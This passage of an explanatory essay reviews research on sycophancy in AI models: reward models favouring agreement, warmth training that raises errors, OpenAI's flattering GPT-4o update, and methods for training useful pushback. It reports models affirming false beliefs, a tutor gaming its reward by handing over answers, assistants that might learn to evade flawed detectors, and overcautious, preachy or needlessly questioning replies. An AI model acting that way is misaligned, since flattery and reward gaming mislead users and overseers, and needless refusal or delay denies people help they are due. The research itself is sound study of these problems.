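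Raters may favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues therefore suspect, but didn't test, that the bias is worse when people rate replies to their own messages, as ChatGPT users do when they click thumbs-up.

They tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement. They used prompts in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the assistant's first reply. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 replies that went along with the user and 64 that put accuracy first, then scored them all with the reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, so the reward models favoured the replies that put accuracy first on most prompts.

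The researchers next had another model write several replies to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, a simple substitute for training called best-of-N. With more replies to choose from, agreement rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. A model trained with reinforcement learning also agreed more than it had before that training.

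These results are better evidence for the mechanism than for the 30% to 40% figure. The researchers' instructions stressed support for one set of replies and accuracy for the other, so the reward models may have been responding partly to tone. The reward models were also much smaller than those companies often use. Some of the "false beliefs" were odd too, with one prompt asking the assistant for its favourite colour and suggesting blue.

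### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction. They look for the assistant that stays as close as possible to the normally trained one while agreeing with false beliefs no more often than the base model did. They prove that there is only one, and that a developer can reach it by subtracting an amount λ from the score of every reply that agrees with a false belief:

λ = (1/β) × log(average weight of agreeing replies / average weight of corrections)

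If the result is negative, λ is zero and the developer changes nothing. In the example of the sister's driving, λ is 0.2, the same as the lead that agreeing replies had. Agreement then returns to 40%.

The penalty doesn't change that 40%, since it only stops training from making things worse. It also requires software that can detect agreement, and a way of knowing which beliefs are false. Agreement is often implicit, as when an assistant helps to draft an angry text without commenting on who was right. An assistant trained against a flawed detector may also learn to agree in ways that the detector misses. The researchers didn't test their penalty. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a similar signal reduced sycophancy, but it isn't known whether the minimal version would preserve more of the other benefits of training.

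A penalty on agreement would also not help the reply that asks a student to try first. By the same algebra, that reply would need a bonus of 0.5 just to stay at 20%. A developer would want to give the bonus only when the user is trying to learn, which is harder to detect than agreement.

### How strongly do people prefer agreement?

The argument depends on raters favouring agreement. The classic evidence for this comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's preference data on 23 features, then checked which features predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Truthful replies were also more likely to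 be preferred.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive flattering reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the flattering reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored lower 45% of the time. Pushback may therefore lower ratings much less if the assistant gives its reasons. Training with this reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so RLHF can't be the only cause.

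Those models are long out of date, and the study of people's choices didn't separate warranted agreement from flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Meta, separates the two in three collections of preference data. An AI grader judged whether each claim by a user was valid and how far each reply endorsed it. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

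| Preference data | Who chose | More agreeable reply preferred | Less agreeable reply preferred | Gap | Gap for valid factual claims | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

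In the remaining comparisons, the two replies were equally agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is right. This counts against the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter them.

This correction is useful but not fully reassuring, because training can make a model more agreeable even when people only slightly prefer agreement. Excluding ties, people picked the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. In the first illustration, 55% was enough to raise agreement by ten points. The comparison is loose, because the illustration used an invented value of β and the more agreeable replies in the datasets may have been better in other ways. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that a reward model trained mostly on valid claims could learn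 to reward agreement in general, including agreement with invalid claims.

The averages also obscure the cases most relevant to quarrels. When Chatbot Arena users made an invalid claim about morality or other people, the gap in favour of agreement was 23.4 points, the largest of any category in the paper's main table. In Community Alignment, preferences in the same category leaned slightly towards pushback. Chatbot Arena users vote on replies to their own messages, so the contrast fits the suspicion that people are worse at judging replies to themselves. However, the datasets differ in many other ways. The researchers didn't train any models on these datasets, so they can't say how much sycophancy each would produce.

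### Automated judges and user profiles

Companies can replace human raters with a language model that scores replies against written criteria, called a rubric. This removes the human rater's wish to hear agreement, but the rubric can still reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

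The researchers then trained versions of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed one of 20 values. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained to suppress it. The gap had grown steadily, from 0.34 percentage points at step 10 to 2.95. But a model trained with a neutral rubric scored 37.9%, so emphasising a value added only about two points. The researchers had picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to produce sycophancy, and with randomly chosen values the effects went in both directions. The study suggests that a careless rubric can encourage flattery, but it doesn't show that company rubrics usually do.

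The largest effect they found came after training. They gave 14 models messages written to draw sycophantic agreement, each suited to a fictional user. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. Agreement rose in every model, by 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference. The effect was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

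An assistant that remembers its users may be less likely to disagree with them, even if its developer trained it well. The test used invented people and messages designed to cause trouble, and the memories that assistants keep of real users are patchier, so the effect could be smaller in ordinary use. The models also varied widely, which suggests that developers can make an assistant that remembers its users without flattering them.

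### Training for warmth

Training can also make models more agreeable when nobody rates their replies. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) told GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a friendlier style without changing the facts. They then trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies, without a reward model or preference data.

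The warmer models made more mistakes on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Error rates rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, though the abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points. When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals', and when users said they were sad, the gap was 11.9 points. In one example, a user who felt down and thought the Earth was flat got sympathy and the answer "You're right, the Earth is flat!"

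Training three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style caused no comparable loss, so the training process itself probably didn't cause the problem. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on most standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests could miss the loss. The researchers suggest that warmth often goes with avoiding contradiction in human writing, and that models learn the two together. But their result covers only one simple way of producing warmth, and they suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists.

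### The GPT-4o episode

Several of these pressures were present in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". The company finished releasing it on Friday 25 April, noticed a problem by Sunday, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

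The reward signal added from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is close to the case Shapira and colleagues worry about, since the people rating the replies had also written the messages. But OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Its early assessment was that each change looked beneficial alone, but that together they made the model more sycophantic. The post reports no experiment that separates the changes, so the episode illustrates the theory but doesn't confirm it.

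OpenAI's pre-release checks failed in a similar way to the training. The new version did well in automated tests of behaviour, but none of them specifically measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but the company trusted the users' reactions and released it. If people like flattery, a flattering assistant will do well in a trial that measures whether they like it. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy and treat concerns about behaviour as grounds to block a release, even when user trials go well.

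Users protested when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o for most people. OpenAI had long since undone the April update, but many users still found GPT-4o warmer than GPT-5. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reported that some users announced they had cancelled their subscriptions. The following Tuesday OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that GPT-4o was back, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025).

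The protesters wanted more than flattery. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts with the hashtag #keep4o. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to the model and 13% described relying on it, often for work. Many people were angry that OpenAI had removed the choice of model without warning. One did not care whether the new model was smarter, because "a lot of smart people are assholes". The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show what the most committed users felt but are weak evidence about everyone else. In a larger collection of posts, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) found that posts about OpenAI's response and whether to trust the company were about as common as posts about people's experiences with GPT-4o.

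The protest nevertheless influenced later models. When OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o for good that February, it said that feedback from people who preferred the model's style and warmth had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It had added settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and it promised to work on "overly cautious or preachy responses". Some users protested again (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), but by then only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day. Most people had accepted the change, but OpenAI had made the newer models friendlier first. A company that adds pushback to its assistant can expect some users to call the assistant preachy, and it may struggle to tell which of them are right and which just dislike being contradicted.

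### What an immediate rating leaves out

People usually rate a reply soon after reading it, but much of the benefit of friction comes later. In the Turkish mathematics trial, direct answers raised grades during practice, and the harm appeared only in an exam without AI. A student choosing between a hint and a full solution during practice would have had good reason to prefer the solution. A reward model that predicted this choice perfectly could still give a higher score to the reply that helped the student less.

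Later ratings are hard to collect. OpenAI doesn't see the student's exam or hear the next phone call with the sister. By the time users know how things turned out, they may have read hundreds of replies, and neither they nor the company can easily tell which one affected the outcome. People who have stopped using the assistant are less likely to answer a survey. After the April episode, OpenAI said it would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" when collecting feedback, but it didn't explain how it would measure this. Satisfaction can be misleading even after a year, because someone who never hears the sister's side may stay content with the advice that ended the relationship.

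The problem is smaller where a computer can check the result. If a program fails its tests, a developer can score the reply as wrong however much the user liked it. Developers depend most on people's reactions for personal advice, which has no such test.

Retention metrics record whether people come back after a day or a month, so they cover a longer period than a single rating. They count against an assistant that pleases people at first but later disappoints them. For example, a freelancer who loses a client because ChatGPT praised a weak proposal may not renew their subscription. OpenAI's pre-release trials already include usage patterns as well as ratings.

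But people also return to things that are bad for them. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants said they were more likely to return to the chatbot that affirmed them. A company that tests several versions of an assistant and keeps the one with the best retention is doing best-of-N with whole assistants instead of single replies. By the same logic, this will tend to strengthen whatever brings people back, good or bad. Pauses and message limits are not part of the model's training, but they are subject to the same selection, because a company can drop them if a trial shows that they reduce use.

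Measuring an assistant by retention can even penalize it for succeeding. A student who has learned to solve quadratic equations stops asking for help with them, and a user who has made peace with their sister no longer needs to talk about the quarrel.

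## Can an assistant be trained to push back at the right moments?

Developers can reward an assistant for something other than a user's immediate approval. Researchers have rewarded remarks that make a group re-examine its assumptions, conversations that end well, advice that holds up once people see the outcome, and tutoring that leaves a student able to solve a new problem. Nearly all of this training used simulated people, who may tolerate friction that real people would resent.

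### Noticing when people disagree

Nath, Graff and colleagues (2025), in *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework*, trained a model to join a group's discussion and prompt people to reflect. Their method looks for a "frictive state", in which group members hold contradictory beliefs about something that matters to the task. In one task, a classic puzzle, the group sees four cards, such as A, D, 4 and 7, and must decide which to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, but many people pick the 4, which can't break the rule. If one member wants to turn over only the A and another wants the 4 as well, the frictive state is a description of that disagreement in ordinary language. To get people to check their reasoning without telling them the answer, the model could ask what they would learn from finding a consonant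 behind the 4.

People rarely make such remarks. Recordings of 500 groups contained fewer than four per group on average. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o read stretches of dialogue, describe the frictive state, and write and score possible interventions. They paired better interventions with worse ones, which gave them 68,618 pairs for the card task.

The usual way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one without needing a separate reward model. The new framework makes this comparison both with and without the description of the disagreement. With the description φ and the dialogue x, the better intervention f₁ leads the worse one f₂ by

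ΔR = log[π(f₁|φ,x) / π₀(f₁|φ,x)] − log[π(f₂|φ,x) / π₀(f₂|φ,x)]

where π₀ is the model before this training and π is the model now. ΔR′ is the same quantity without φ. Training minimises the average of

(1 − β(ΔR + ΔR′))²

which is zero when the two leads add up to 1/β. A smaller β therefore moves the model further from its starting point. (Shapira and colleagues use the letter the other way round, so in their formula a larger β does this.) In the tests the model sees only the dialogue and has to notice the disagreement itself.

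GPT-4o then compared each trained model's interventions with those of a model that had only learned to imitate good examples. On the card task, the new framework won 75.7% of the time and DPO won 70.8%. On a second task, in which groups work out the weights of coloured blocks, the win rates were 91.5% and 82.9% for simulated conversations, and 90.9% and 89.0% for transcripts of real groups. The difference for real groups was within the margin of error. GPT-4o also wrote and scored the training data, so its comparisons may have favoured models that had learned its preferences.

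Nobody answered these interventions, so the comparison can't show whether they helped. A follow-up, *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy, 2025), placed the trained models in simulated groups whose members were all copies of GPT-4o-mini. Groups with the friction-trained model solved the card task 48.5% of the time, against 41.8% for groups with the DPO model. On the block task, the DPO groups agreed on slightly more after a penalty for errors, but their error rate was more than twice as high (16.6% against 7.1%).

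The researchers also ran a version in which they told the simulated members to acknowledge each intervention but not act on it. Surprisingly, groups with the friction-trained model did better this way, solving the card task 52.6% of the time. Nath and colleagues suggest that repeating the same claims helped the groups converge. If so, some of the benefit may come from longer discussion rather than from what the model said. Every group in the study had an intervening model, so the results rank the training methods but don't show that any of them works better than no intervention.

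### Rewarding the whole conversation

A clarifying question often looks unhelpful at first because it delays the answer. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, gave credit for what happens next. For each possible reply, they had a language model play the user for the next few turns and scored the conversations that resulted:

reward = average of (task success + interactivity − length penalty)

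Another language model judged interactivity, and the length penalty grew with the amount of text, up to a limit. The simulated user had a goal that the assistant couldn't see. In one example, the user wanted code to split a text file into words. Asking which tool to use earned nothing for immediate success because it produced no code, but it scored well once the simulated user had answered and the assistant had written the right program. The researchers used these rewards to train Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, with two standard algorithms, DPO and PPO.

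The researchers then had 201 people each write a document with one of three assistants: the original model, the original model instructed to ask follow-up questions, or the trained model. Compared with the original model, the trained one raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. People took longer with the instructed model than with the trained one, and one person complained that it kept asking the same things. So questions can save users work, but an assistant has to learn when to ask them. However, these questions helped people get what they already wanted, which is easier to reward than an objection to what they want. The reward also directly favored interactivity, so the trained model may have asked some of the extra questions because the judge had scored such questions highly.

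The choice of simulated user also affects how well training works. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained otherwise identical assistants with different simulated users and tested them on writing tasks with 283 people. When an ordinary language model had played the user, people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. When the simulator had learned from real users' messages, people preferred the trained assistant 58.1% of the time. Models that merely play a user tend to be cooperative and write orderly requests, unlike real people, who leave things out and express frustration.

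CollabLLM did please real users after training against a role-played user, so such simulators don't always fail. But people in both studies gave their reactions during or just after the conversation, so the results don't show whether a better simulator would help to train pushback that people dislike at first but appreciate later.

### Rating advice after the outcome

A shopping assistant can earn a good rating by saying that a television has 8K resolution when it doesn't, because the buyer finds out only later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a language model play the customer, make a decision and see a simulated outcome before comparing two conversations. They trained the assistant on 10,000 of these comparisons. The simulated outcome needn't be perfectly accurate, because exaggeration can raise a customer's hopes but can't change the outcome if the simulator doesn't see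 the conversation.

The researchers tested this with 200 people. Each person had a requirement to meet, asked an assistant questions and decided whether to buy something. They then rated the assistant, learned whether anything they had bought met the requirement, and rated the assistant again. Utility was −1 for an unsuitable purchase and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable purchase, it was the price of the cheapest option that met the requirement divided by the price paid.

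| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

This is the strongest evidence from real people for changing the training signal. The more truthful assistant's immediate ratings were almost as high, so a company that looked only at those would have seen no reason to prefer it. But the test used prewritten replies and assigned requirements, and the improvement carried over only weakly to flattery. On a general measure of sycophancy, where lower is better, the new training lowered the original model's score only from 0.685 to 0.667.

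Family quarrels are also harder to simulate than purchases. A simulator can look up whether a television has 8K resolution, but it would have to guess how the sister will react to an angry text. If its only information about her is the user's account, it may predict that she will behave as badly as the user says. Liang and colleagues accept that multi-stage situations will need more elaborate simulations.

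### Teaching without telling

*From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) describes a tutor trained by reinforcement learning on conversations with a simulated student. The reward combined the student's success on the problem with judges' ratings of the teaching, and a weight set how much the ratings counted. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) point out in *The Assistance Dilemma* that the student was tested with the tutor's words still in view, so the tutor could raise the score by giving the answer.

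Their own method, EDUARDO, tests the student on a similar problem with new numbers or a new story, and hides everything the tutor said. The student has only what it wrote itself. If the student improves, the reward starts from

gain = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

where p₀ is the chance of solving the new problem before the conversation and p₁ the chance afterwards. A student who goes from 40% to 55% has a gain of 0.25, a quarter of the possible improvement. The tutor receives a fixed penalty instead if a judge finds that it said anything false or handed over the solution.

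That penalty was necessary. Without it, a small version of the tutor gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, compared with 31% with it. The student's gain was almost the same (0.23 without the penalty, 0.25 with it). Giving the answer no longer raised the tutor's score, but it didn't lower it either, so training didn't remove the behavior. The researchers ran this comparison only once, on their smallest model.

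In the largest version, requests for the student to justify a step rose from 9.0% to 21.8% of the tutor's moves, although the reward didn't explicitly include them. The tutor also stopped setting independent work. The benefits of independent work appear over several problems, but each training conversation covered only one, so even a reward based on learning can miss them. The student used in training was a small language model, which couldn't get bored or open another chatbot as a teenager can. The study didn't test whether human pupils learned more.

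### Is an instruction enough?

Writing an instruction is much easier than retraining a model, and a detailed one can work very well. Macina and colleagues compared tutors in simulated sessions based on real lessons. With a plain prompt, their largest trained tutor scored 0.76 out of 1 for not helping too much, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.67. When the prompt spelled out the marking criteria, Claude scored 0.97 and the trained tutor 0.86. On pressing students to reason carefully, Claude was slightly ahead with the plain prompt (0.48 against 0.44) and further ahead with the detailed one (0.92 against 0.67). Because the detailed prompt included the marking criteria, the scores partly measure how well the models followed it. Still, a company that already has a capable assistant might start with a careful instruction.

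A brief instruction in the middle of a conversation seems much weaker. Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, ran small experiments in which simulated users made delusional claims. Telling the assistant to "be honest" on the fourth turn produced clear pushback, but the assistant was agreeing again within a few turns of the user returning to the subject. It didn't lack the knowledge to disagree, because it criticised the same claims correctly when given them outside the conversation. Luthra suspects that the assistant's own earlier agreement outweighed the correction, but did not test this, and ran most of the experiments on one model, Claude Haiku 5.5. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) supports the suspicion, finding that a chatbot's consistency with its earlier replies can carry its errors forward and reinforce the user's beliefs.

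If this is right, developers could have a fresh copy of the model assess an important claim without seeing the earlier flattery. They could also renew the instruction as the conversation changes. *AI Psychosis* (2026) describes a prompt that gives the assistant a score for how delusional the user's latest message appears. The assistant can be more careful when the score rises, but a false alarm could lead it to treat a novelist as unwell when they are only describing a character.

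### Counting unnecessary pushback

An assistant that questioned everything would pass any test that counted only flattery. It would also contradict people who were right and delay those who needed a quick answer. Only some of the studies use scores that would reveal these mistakes.

| Study | Contradicting someone who is right | Unnecessary questions or delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nath and colleagues, friction training | No separate count | Not counted, because the model intervenes in every test |
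| Nath and colleagues, simulated groups | Lowers accuracy if members switch to a wrong answer | Not counted, because the model intervenes on every turn |
| Wu and colleagues | Lowers task success if it spoils the result | Length penalty, users' time and a count of questions about clear requests |
| Liang and colleagues | Utility of 0 if it puts someone off a suitable purchase | Not counted |
| Macina and colleagues | A wrong correction brings the fixed penalty | Long turns reduce the reward |

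*PEARL* (2026), another method for training tutors, subtracts points for extra turns and scores how well the tutor manages the student's mental load. This discourages a tutor from asking questions indefinitely.

How often people change their minds is a poor measure of success. Under ordinary conditions, members of the simulated groups changed their minds most often when their group's model had been trained with PPO, but those groups improved least. The shopping study couldn't detect when the assistant had talked someone out of buying a good product, because people who bought nothing learned nothing more about the products before giving their second rating. Nath and colleagues warn that too much friction could halt a collaboration. They suggest letting the model intervene only when the task is at risk of failing, or limiting how often it can intervene.

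Wu and colleagues provide the clearest count of unnecessary clarifying questions. Training raised the share of ambiguous requests that their assistant asked about from 16.3% to 52.8%, but it also lowered the share of clear requests that the assistant answered directly from 90.4% to 72.3%. The trained assistant therefore asked for clarification on more than a quarter of the requests that didn't need it.

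The researchers average the two success rates, which puts the trained model ahead, at 62.6% against 53.3%. This gives ambiguous and clear questions equal weight, as if they were equally common. If an unnecessary question is as bad as a wrong guess, the trained model does better only when more than about a third of questions are ambiguous. If it is half as bad, the threshold falls to about a fifth. An extra question is a small nuisance to someone choosing a holiday, but a parent whose child has just swallowed bleach needs to be told to call for emergency help before answering anything.

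For personal advice, a fair test could use pairs of stories that differ in one important fact. For example, a user might call their sister selfish in both stories, but in the first she did all the driving last spring, and in the second she had promised to drive this month and didn't. An assistant should object to "selfish" more readily in the first story. If it objects equally in both, it hasn't learned when to disagree.

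### What would the assistant need to know?

The researchers gave every simulated conversation a purpose. CollabLLM's user had a document or program in mind, the shopper had a requirement, the student was there to learn, and the groups had a puzzle with a correct answer. The reward could therefore measure whether a question or objection had helped. Ordinary users often don't say what they want, and may not have decided. A person who asks about a quarrel may want to make peace, arrange next week's driving or feel less alone, and an objection that helps with one of these may make another harder.

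The assistant also needs some idea of how likely the user is to be wrong, how serious a mistake would be and what the user has already considered. The conversation may already contain much of this. When the purpose is unclear and there is time, the assistant can ask one question, such as whether the user wants help deciding what to say to the sister or just wants to talk. Memory of earlier conversations could make the question unnecessary, though Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that information about a user can also make models agree too readily.

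Timing also depends on which of the user's problems is most urgent. If their father has an appointment at nine tomorrow and nobody to drive him, the assistant should first help find him a lift. It can raise the sister's side of the story once he has one.

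## Should an assistant ever withhold validation that a user wants?

An assistant trained to push back at the right moments will still meet users who want a particular answer. When the user in the quarrel over the hospital appointments asks, "I was right, wasn't I?", the assistant could give several answers that would disappoint them.

An assistant could decline to endorse what the user did. It might say that it has heard only one side, or that calling the sister selfish was unfair given what she did last spring. It could also hold back kindness, for example by not telling the user that driving their father every week for two months was generous, so that they will toughen up or ring a friend. Or it could withhold sympathy until the user has written a hundred words from the sister's point of view.

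Honesty is enough reason to withhold validation. An assistant that doesn't know whether the user was right shouldn't say they were, whatever the effect on the user's mood or friendships. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) rules out even white lies. If a user who cheated on their girlfriend asks whether she will forgive them, the assistant must not say it is sure she will. It should say it can't predict this and offer to talk about how people rebuild trust. An assistant also has to be open about withholding validation. Cheng and colleagues' participants often took neutral replies as quiet agreement, so avoiding the question of blame may also mislead the user.

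When a kind remark is true, honesty is no reason to withhold it and can be a reason to say it. OpenAI says an assistant lies by omission if it deliberately withholds information that would materially change the user's understanding. If someone asks whether their wedding speech is good, and it is, a reply that mentions only the weak ending misleads them. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user announces that they got into law school. OpenAI recommends a reply that celebrates with them, and marks as a violation one that asks whether they feel ready for so much work.

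Honesty doesn't justify making a user earn a reply either, since the assistant would say the same thing once the user had earned it. Anyone who defends this, or defends withholding kindness, has to argue that the user will be better off, that the assistant can tell this, and that it may act without asking the user.

### The case for leaving it to the user

Paternalism means interfering with people for their own good without their agreement. An adult who wants a kind word after a bad day usually knows more about their own life than an assistant does. Amanda Askell, a lead author of Claude's constitution, says in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) that people like others "looking out for us without being paternalistic". She also thinks that saying something hard to hear can be a way of caring for someone, if it isn't harsh. These views are compatible as long as what the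 assistant says is true and the user is free to ignore it, but rationing kindness is harder to reconcile with either.

Some people enjoy praise even when they recognize it as flattery. One user quoted in Caddy's (2026) *I thought AI's constant praise was annoying* said, "I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits". It is hard to see what right a company has to take that enjoyment away.

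But the same person may later ask whether to remortgage their house to open a café, and the "brilliant!" that was harmless when they asked about a haircut could lead them to lose the house. Many users are also less aware of flattery, since people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often didn't recognise it. An assistant could keep its cheerful tone for people who like it and still give a sober answer when they ask for a judgment.

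Withholding validation also harms some people much more than others. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) note in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* that even simple voice-based agents can help autistic adolescents and people with limited mobility or multiple sclerosis. Someone who types five words a minute with an eye tracker would need twenty minutes to write a hundred words about their sister, and a nurse with ten minutes between shifts would have to give up. In Nautilus' *What's Wrong with Having an AI Friend?* (2025), Paul Bloom imagines an 80-year-old with dementia whose family never visits, and points out that a chatbot would listen for hours even if they repeated themselves. Withholding kindness to make this person turn to friends would be cruel, and it wouldn't work.

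A friend who misjudges what somebody needs hurts one person, but a company repeats its mistake with every user in the same position. If a rule is wrong for 1% of a hundred million users, it is wrong for a million people. The harm from flattery multiplies in the same way, so scale alone doesn't show that assistants should give users the validation they want. It does strengthen the case against rules that help most people a little and hurt a few badly. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose that a cooler reply does one unit of good to a lonely user who has friends to turn to and five units of harm to one who has nobody. The rule then does more good than harm only if more than five in six of the users it affects have friends to turn to.

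### The case for sometimes holding back

What people want now can conflict with other things they want. Knox and colleagues call serving the present want "first-order" agency and give the example of handing a cigarette to someone who craves one but also wants to quit. They list designing for the present want among the possible causes of harm from AI companions, but present their causal claims as hypotheses to test. Bloom thinks people benefit from others who disagree with them and "don't listen to every story we tell". He worries most about young people, who he thinks don't get better without pushback.

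OpenAI accepts a limited version of this argument. In one of its examples, a user who is sick of their job asks for a resignation letter because they are quitting tomorrow, but they have previously told the assistant that saving for a house and having a stable income are top priorities. The recommended reply reminds them of this and suggests other options before drafting anything, and OpenAI marks simply writing the letter as a violation. But it also says the assistant should raise such conflicts briefly and respect the user's decision once they understand the concern.

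Even this may go wrong if the assistant's information is old. The user may have inherited some money, or decided last night that a house wasn't worth another year in that office. People change their minds, so an earlier goal isn't automatically more authentic than a later wish. Considered goals are therefore a better reason to remind people of what they wanted than to hold them to it. Enforcement is easier to defend when the person has asked for it, like a smoker who gives a friend their cigarettes and says not to hand them back before Monday.

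A company could avoid the argument with the user by hiding the friction, for example by making the assistant slightly duller after the tenth message about the sister without telling anyone. This could work better than a notice, because people don't resent an obstacle they haven't noticed. But the user may conclude that their problem is boring or that they said something wrong, and they can't switch off a feature they don't know about. OpenAI forbids the assistant to steer users towards an agenda of its own, including by concealing relevant facts or emphasising them selectively. A company that hid the friction might reply that the agenda is the user's, because the user would want to depend on the assistant less, but only the user can confirm that and the company hasn't asked them.

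### An assistant that is rude on request

In *Antagonistic AI*, Cai, Arawjo and Glassman (2024) propose AI systems designed to be disagreeable, critical or rude, or to interrupt the user. Such a system might play an opponent in a game or attack the user's ideas, behaviour, appearance or character. The researchers suggest this could build resilience, strengthen arguments or entertain people.

Three researchers first tried antagonistic chatbots on themselves. One described a personal difficulty to a chatbot, which replied flippantly that the researcher had better things to do. The researcher put down the phone and did something else. GPT-4 had answered the same problem with "I'm sorry you feel that way" and a list of suggestions, which kept the researcher chatting without relieving any distress. Another of the three still regularly brainstorms with "Debbie Downer", a chatbot that harshly criticises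 every idea. But when they tried Llama-2, it told one of them that quitting smoking was a stupid idea and that they probably weren't serious about it.

The researchers also held a two-hour workshop in which 17 people invented such systems. One team's Holmes.ai would scold users who were about to overspend on food delivery. Another team proposed a Coming-Out Assistant, which would play hostile relatives so that young LGBTQ+ people could practise their replies. Participants struggled to say what these systems should aim for. A system meant to stop a bad habit can end up spoiling someone's enjoyment of life, and an outsider can't easily tell which it is doing.

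Cai and colleagues set three conditions for hostile systems: consent, context and framing. Users must opt in after a thorough briefing and be able to stop at any time. Someone who agrees to harsh criticism of their ideas hasn't agreed to attacks on their identity. Designers must also consider the user's state of mind, since a system that helps someone one day may hurt them another. They should let users report their own state even if the system also uses sensors to detect it. Finally, users should understand the purpose of the hostility and the role the system is playing. The researchers also recommend a debrief afterwards.

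The paper didn't test whether antagonism helps anyone. The people who benefited had designed the chatbots, and the workshop participants came from university mailing lists and personal networks. In the story about the phone, a cold reply did send someone back to their life, as advocates of withholding validation hope it will, but the same words might have left a more fragile person feeling worthless.

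Antagonistic AI requires consent, so it supports friction only for people who ask for it, though people sometimes cite it in support of friction in general. Cai and colleagues object to the paternalism of current assistants, and complain that designers assume what is good for some is good for all. Designers who made an assistant withhold sympathy from everybody would be making the same assumption. Winecoff (2025), in *Artificial Sweeteners*, makes a more cautious case for "productive friction". She also wants users to consent, and thinks clinicians, social workers and patients should help design any such system for people with mental health problems. She warns that users may stop using an AI system if they feel it is always picking a fight.

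### What the companies tell their assistants to do

OpenAI gives each rule in its Model Spec a level of authority, which determines who can set it aside.

| Rule | Level | Who can set it aside |
|---|---|---|
| Don't undermine users' relationships with other people | Root | Nobody using the assistant or building on it |
| Don't lie, and don't be sycophantic | User | A user or developer who explicitly says so |
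| Point out conflicts with the user's long-term goals | Guideline | A user or developer, even by implication |

Under these rules, an assistant shouldn't tell a white lie to someone who is only fishing for reassurance, but it can apparently flatter someone who explicitly asks for it. OpenAI also promises that customisation in ChatGPT will never override rules above the guideline level, and it isn't obvious how that fits with allowing flattery on request. Perhaps a user can ask for flattery in a conversation, but OpenAI can't offer a flattering personality as a setting.

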